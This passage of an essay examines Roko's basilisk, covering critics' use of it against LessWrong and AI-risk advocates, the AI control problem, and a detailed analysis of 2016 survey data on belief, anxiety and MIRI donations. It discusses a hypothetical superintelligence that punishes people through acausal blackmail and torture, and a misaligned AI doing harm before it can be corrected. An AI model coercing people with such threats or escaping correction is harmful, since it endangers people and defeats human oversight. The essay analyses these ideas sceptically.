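Other critics make an argument that doesn't depend on anyone having believed the basilisk. They reason that LessWrong produced it, its founder panicked about it, and many of the same people now warn about AI. If these people showed such poor judgement on one question about future machines, they conclude, nobody should trust them on another. Brown used the basilisk in this way to discredit talk of superintelligence, and West Coast Stat Views took up that argument in July 2026.

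Judgement does matter here, because most people can't check forecasts about AI for themselves and have to decide whom to listen to. The episode gave them reasons for doubt, some of which came from LessWrong users. One wrote in the xkcd thread that he had idealised Yudkowsky "to an unhealthy degree" and that the basilisk had helped him see that Yudkowsky was human, though he still trusted Yudkowsky's judgement far above his own. Another reported that Yudkowsky had removed several people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning after they took part in threads about the Slate article. Yudkowsky replied that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were only one of his targets. The removals suggest that he handled criticism of the basilisk badly, but they are poor evidence that he believed in it.

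Still, the deletion and its aftermath are limited evidence. In 2015 the blogger Chris Hallquist, by then writing as Topher, made a broader case against LessWrong, accusing it of "crackpot tendencies". Alexander's reply on Slate Star Codex lists four main charges against Yudkowsky, and the basilisk isn't among them. Hallquist thought that Yudkowsky was far too confident about the many-worlds interpretation, treated hard philosophical problems as easy, was certain cryonics would work, and relied on a dubious diet writer.

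Alexander's main objection was that Hallquist kept misrepresenting Yudkowsky, most of the ideas in question and LessWrong as a whole. For instance, he found a comment in which Yudkowsky told readers of his quantum physics posts to check a textbook and ask a physicist they trusted. But he agreed that Yudkowsky was often overconfident. He also argued that a founder's mistakes are a poor guide to a movement. Isaac Newton's belief that the dimensions of Solomon's Temple held the secrets of the universe doesn't count against his theory of gravity.

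The comparison with Newton is imperfect because other people have tested his theory of gravity for centuries, and nobody can yet do that for predictions about superintelligence. The judgement of the people making those predictions therefore matters more. But that is a reason to look at their whole record, as Hallquist tried to do, and not just its most embarrassing episode. Poor judgement would also be a reason to discount only what they say on their own authority. Many researchers who worry about AI have no connection with LessWrong, and Roko's post there doesn't weaken their arguments.

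Those arguments don't use the basilisk. The usual one starts with the possibility that developers will build AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. Nobody knows how to give such a system goals it can safely pursue on its own, a difficulty that LessWrong's wiki editors call the control problem. A system with the wrong goals might then do enormous harm before anyone could correct it. You can accept or reject each of these steps without an opinion on acausal trade, simulated copies of the dead or what a future AI would do to people who hadn't donated.

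Yudkowsky became interested in decision theory because of the control problem. He has argued that unless people understand decision theory properly, they risk building machines whose behaviour is erratic or hard to model. A serious flaw in TDT would therefore matter to that research, but the control problem would remain. Roko's argument requires a superintelligence whose builders gave it the goals they intended, whereas the more common fear is that builders won't be able to do so.

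## How many people accepted or feared the argument

Critics and defenders argued for almost six years about what LessWrong users thought of Roko's argument before a survey asked them. The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey ran from 24 March to 1 May and had 3,083 respondents. "Diaspora" referred to the many readers who had moved from LessWrong to related blogs. Of those who answered a question about their reading, 13% said they regularly read LessWrong and 64% said they regularly read Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex. The results therefore describe the wider rationalist community better than they describe the forum's active users.

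A pseudonymous user called namespace analysed the survey answers and published the part about the basilisk on 25 June 2016, according to LessWrong's *Surveys*, a list of the site's polls. The basilisk had a whole section of the questionnaire because namespace thought that one or two questions would leave too much room for speculation. Of the 2,077 people who answered the opening question, 1,521 said they knew what the thought experiment was and 158 said they had only heard of it. Asked where they had read the argument, 323 people chose Roko's post, 314 chose RationalWiki and 71 chose a news article.

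### Acceptance

The survey's next question was whether Roko's argument is correct. Of the 1,469 people who answered, 1,055 (71.8%) said no and 75 (5.1%) said yes. The other 339 (23.1%) chose a middle option, that the argument is correct but its logical conclusions don't apply "for other reasons".

It would be misleading to add the two kinds of yes together and report that 28% of the community thinks the basilisk is correct. Someone who chose the middle option might think that an AI of Roko's design would have a reason to punish people, but that nobody will build one, or that people can defeat the threat by ignoring it. A striking number of respondents saw something in Roko's reasoning, but those who chose the middle option also said that his conclusions don't apply, so it makes little sense to count them as people who expect an AI to punish them.

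A defender would argue that 75 is too high. Eight of them had said they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was, and leaving them out lowers the share to 4.6%. Surveys also attract joke answers. Rationalists call the few per cent of people who will agree to anything the "lizardman constant", after poll respondents who said lizard people run the world. namespace regretted not asking whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, which would have given some idea of how many people were joking.

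Jokes probably explain only part of the 5%. Elsewhere in the 2016 survey, namespace had listed an invented story among the real ones to catch people who falsely claimed to have read everything. Seven people said they had read all of it, and only one of them had called the basilisk correct. The 2023 census asked for the probability that Obama is a hippopotamus. Of the 513 people who answered, two were practically certain of it and a third put it at 69.42%. The same rate of joke answers in 2016 would give about nine among 1,469 people. According to *2022 Survey Results*, nobody gave the lizard people more than a 7% chance of controlling the world. The number of jokers in 2016 could be higher than nine, because these later questions asked for a number instead of a yes or no and the basilisk is a more tempting subject for a joke, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near the 75 people who called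 the basilisk correct.

Some believers may have hidden their opinion to avoid ridicule. Eight people declined to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but answered the question about depression that came right after that section. If all eight were secret believers, the share of believers would rise only to 5.6%. Others could have lied. namespace, who had met many LessWrong users and never knowingly met a believer, doubted that many had, but that is only an impression. Respondents to these surveys don't seem especially shy, since 17 of 169 people in *2022 Survey Results* said that LessWrong is a cult.

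It is harder to tell what the 75 meant by "correct". Another question asked whether thought experiments like the basilisk are dangerous and offered several possible reasons. Only 36 of the 75 thought they were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which presumably means that thinking about them could expose a person to blackmail. In Roko's argument, this happens to anyone who understands it, so the other 39 must have had something weaker in mind or not have thought about it much. Some may have agreed with Roko's real conclusion, that nobody should build an AI of this design, which is not the belief that critics mock. That leaves 36 people, about 2.5% of those who answered, who fit the usual picture of a believer.

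Far more people thought such ideas could be dangerous than accepted Roko's argument. The decision theory worried 199 respondents (13%), a view closer to Yudkowsky's than to Roko's. Another 194 saw only a social danger, such as a cult using the idea. The most common reason for seeing a danger, which 253 people chose, was that these thought experiments "make everybody involved look foolish". A little over half of respondents saw no danger.

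### Anxiety

Fear was more common than belief. About one respondent in five (20.6%) had at some time felt anxious about the basilisk, even if only for a second, but more than half of them chose the answer "Yes but only because I worry about everything". When asked whether they were worried at that moment, 5.5% said yes, and two thirds of those said they worry about everything. They had just answered several questions about the basilisk and worrying, which probably raised the figure.

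The survey also asked for the longest time people had ever spent worrying about it, and 1,518 answered.

| Longest time spent worrying | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 714 |
| A few seconds | 15.6% | 237 |
| A minute | 19.6% | 298 |
| An hour | 11.6% | 176 |
| One to three days | 4.5% | 68 |
| A week or a month | 1.1% | 17 |
| More than a month | 0.5% | 8 |

namespace made a mistake here that favours LessWrong. The published analysis gives 93.8% as the share of worriers who never worried for more than an hour. In fact, that is roughly the share of all respondents (93.9%, correctly rounded), including the 714 who had never worried at all. Among the 804 who had worried, the share is 88.4%. The remaining 93 people had worried for a day or longer, so lasting worry was nearly twice as common among worriers as the analysis implies.

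Although 804 people reported a spell of worrying about the basilisk, only 331 had said that they ever felt anxious about it, so hundreds must have reported worrying that they didn't regard as anxiety. Perhaps they meant that they had spent a minute wondering whether the argument worked. The short times in the table are therefore poor evidence of distress. The long ones are harder to dismiss, especially the four answers of "Years".

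The answers also bear on the suggestion, which David Auerbach repeated in Slate, that the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". When namespace compared anxiety about the basilisk across mental health conditions, autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt it, but the increase was much larger among people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder. That fits the emails RationalWiki's editors received from readers who were upset by an argument they considered silly. It also suggests that whether the basilisk troubles someone depends a lot on how they handle frightening thoughts in general.

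### Donations to MIRI

The survey offers a partial test of the claim that the basilisk brings in money. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as other respondents to have donated to MIRI. But they made up roughly 5% of respondents and gave roughly 5% of all the money respondents reported donating, about $6,600.

Spread over all 75, it comes to $88 each. Roko's AI was supposed to punish anyone who understood the threat and gave less than 100% of their disposable income, so such a small average suggests that they weren't very afraid of it.

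The higher rate of giving doesn't show that the basilisk led people to donate. People who had ever worried about the basilisk were also about twice as likely to donate, and the most common gift among them was $10. namespace suggested that someone who can worry about the basilisk probably already worries about AI and donates for that reason. Donating to MIRI could also have led people to the basilisk, since donors had more reason than most people to read about MIRI's ideas. People who chose the middle option were no more likely to donate than people who rejected the argument, which you wouldn't expect if Roko's reasoning had moved people to give.

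The basilisk could still have had some effect, since hearing about it could lead a person to MIRI without convincing them that the threat was real. The survey can't separate that from an ordinary interest in AI risk. Its donation figures also depend on what anonymous people said they gave, and namespace warned that a single troll claiming a plausible $50,000 could ruin the totals. namespace thought that any money MIRI gained from the basilisk was unlikely to make up for lost donations and the damage to its cause.

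### What the survey leaves out

The respondents were volunteers, and fewer than half of them answered the question about correctness. Many of the others had quit the very long questionnaire before reaching it, or didn't know the argument. People seriously distressed by the basilisk had reason to avoid a page full of questions about it, so the survey may have missed some of the worst cases.

The survey also provides very little evidence about AI safety researchers. Only 79 respondents, or 3.5% of those who gave a profession, worked or studied in AI, and the survey had no question about whether they worked on safety. The respondents were blog readers, most of them programmers, students or people in unrelated jobs, so neither critics nor defenders of the AI safety field can use the 5% figure to support their case.

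The results are also ten years old. In the 2023 census, more than half of those who said how long they had been in the community had joined within the previous five years, after the 2016 survey. The published results for 2022, 2023 and 2024 include no question about the basilisk. In 2024, 62 respondents described themselves as members of the AI alignment community, and their answers to such a question would have been more relevant to the charge than anything in the 2016 data. The announcement of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) doesn't mention the basilisk, and LessWrong's list of surveys had no results for that census by June 2026. Its organiser, who goes by Screwtape, started from the 2024 questions, so the census probably didn't include a question about the basilisk either.

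### Individual cases

The earliest report of a frightened person is in Roko's post, which mentioned someone at SIAI who was having nightmares about the idea. The report covers only one unnamed person, but SIAI was an AI safety organisation, so this case is stronger evidence that people in the field were afraid than accounts of anxious forum users are.

Slate later claimed that Roko gave several users nightmares. This case can't support that claim, because Roko's post was already reporting these nightmares and so can't have caused them. Slate probably took the plural from Yudkowsky's deletion notice. It may still have been right that several people were frightened. By 2016, 25 survey respondents had worried about the basilisk for a week or more.

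Before the survey, Gwern Branwen, a writer and longtime LessWrong user, wrote, "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously." He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who was affected, and how, when they knew no affected people and were talking to users who weren't affected. The survey largely supports his guess, if "very seriously" means more than brief worry.

People who fear the basilisk still turn up on LessWrong. Long after the ban ended, one of them wrote the post arguing that the basilisk may work on humans. The post was for readers who had thought about the subject so much that they no longer felt safe ignoring it. Its writer had first asked other users for counterarguments. A user called tailcalled replied that an AI might find it useful to adopt a decision theory that allows acausal deals, but only deals that start after it adopts the theory. It would then have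 no reason to punish anyone for what they did before it existed. Another user, interstice, raised the familiar objection that rival AIs could make competing threats.

Neither reply settled the matter for the author. The author replied to the first that in Newcomb's problem a choice seems to affect a prediction Omega has already made, so an AI's policy might similarly influence its own past. The author replied to the second that AIs clever enough to compete in this way could also agree among themselves. The author found some comfort in the idea that intelligent beings might share a norm against such threats, but still wanted proof that no AI would carry one out, because torture would be so much worse than anything at stake on the other side. Someone who wants proof for that reason can stay frightened of an argument without thinking it probable.

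The author also claimed that "large numbers of humans" are deeply disturbed by the basilisk, and used this as evidence that an AI would find the threat worth making, but gave no figures. In the 2016 survey, eight people out of 1,518 had worried for more than a month. The author began the post by acknowledging what looks like a consensus on LessWrong that this kind of extortion doesn't work on people. That acknowledgement is useful evidence because it comes from someone the consensus didn't reassure.

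The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, the blogger after whom the Zizians are named, was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her until the end of the universe. This shows that at least one person in or near the rationalist community came to believe in a threat of this general kind.

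But the threat LaSota feared differs from the one Roko described. Roko's AI was friendly and punished people for doing too little to save the world, whereas LaSota expected hostile AIs to punish her for doing too much. She therefore had a reason to stop, while Roko's argument would have been a reason to carry on and give more. The threat she feared is closer to the more general kind of blackmail that worried Yudkowsky in 2010.
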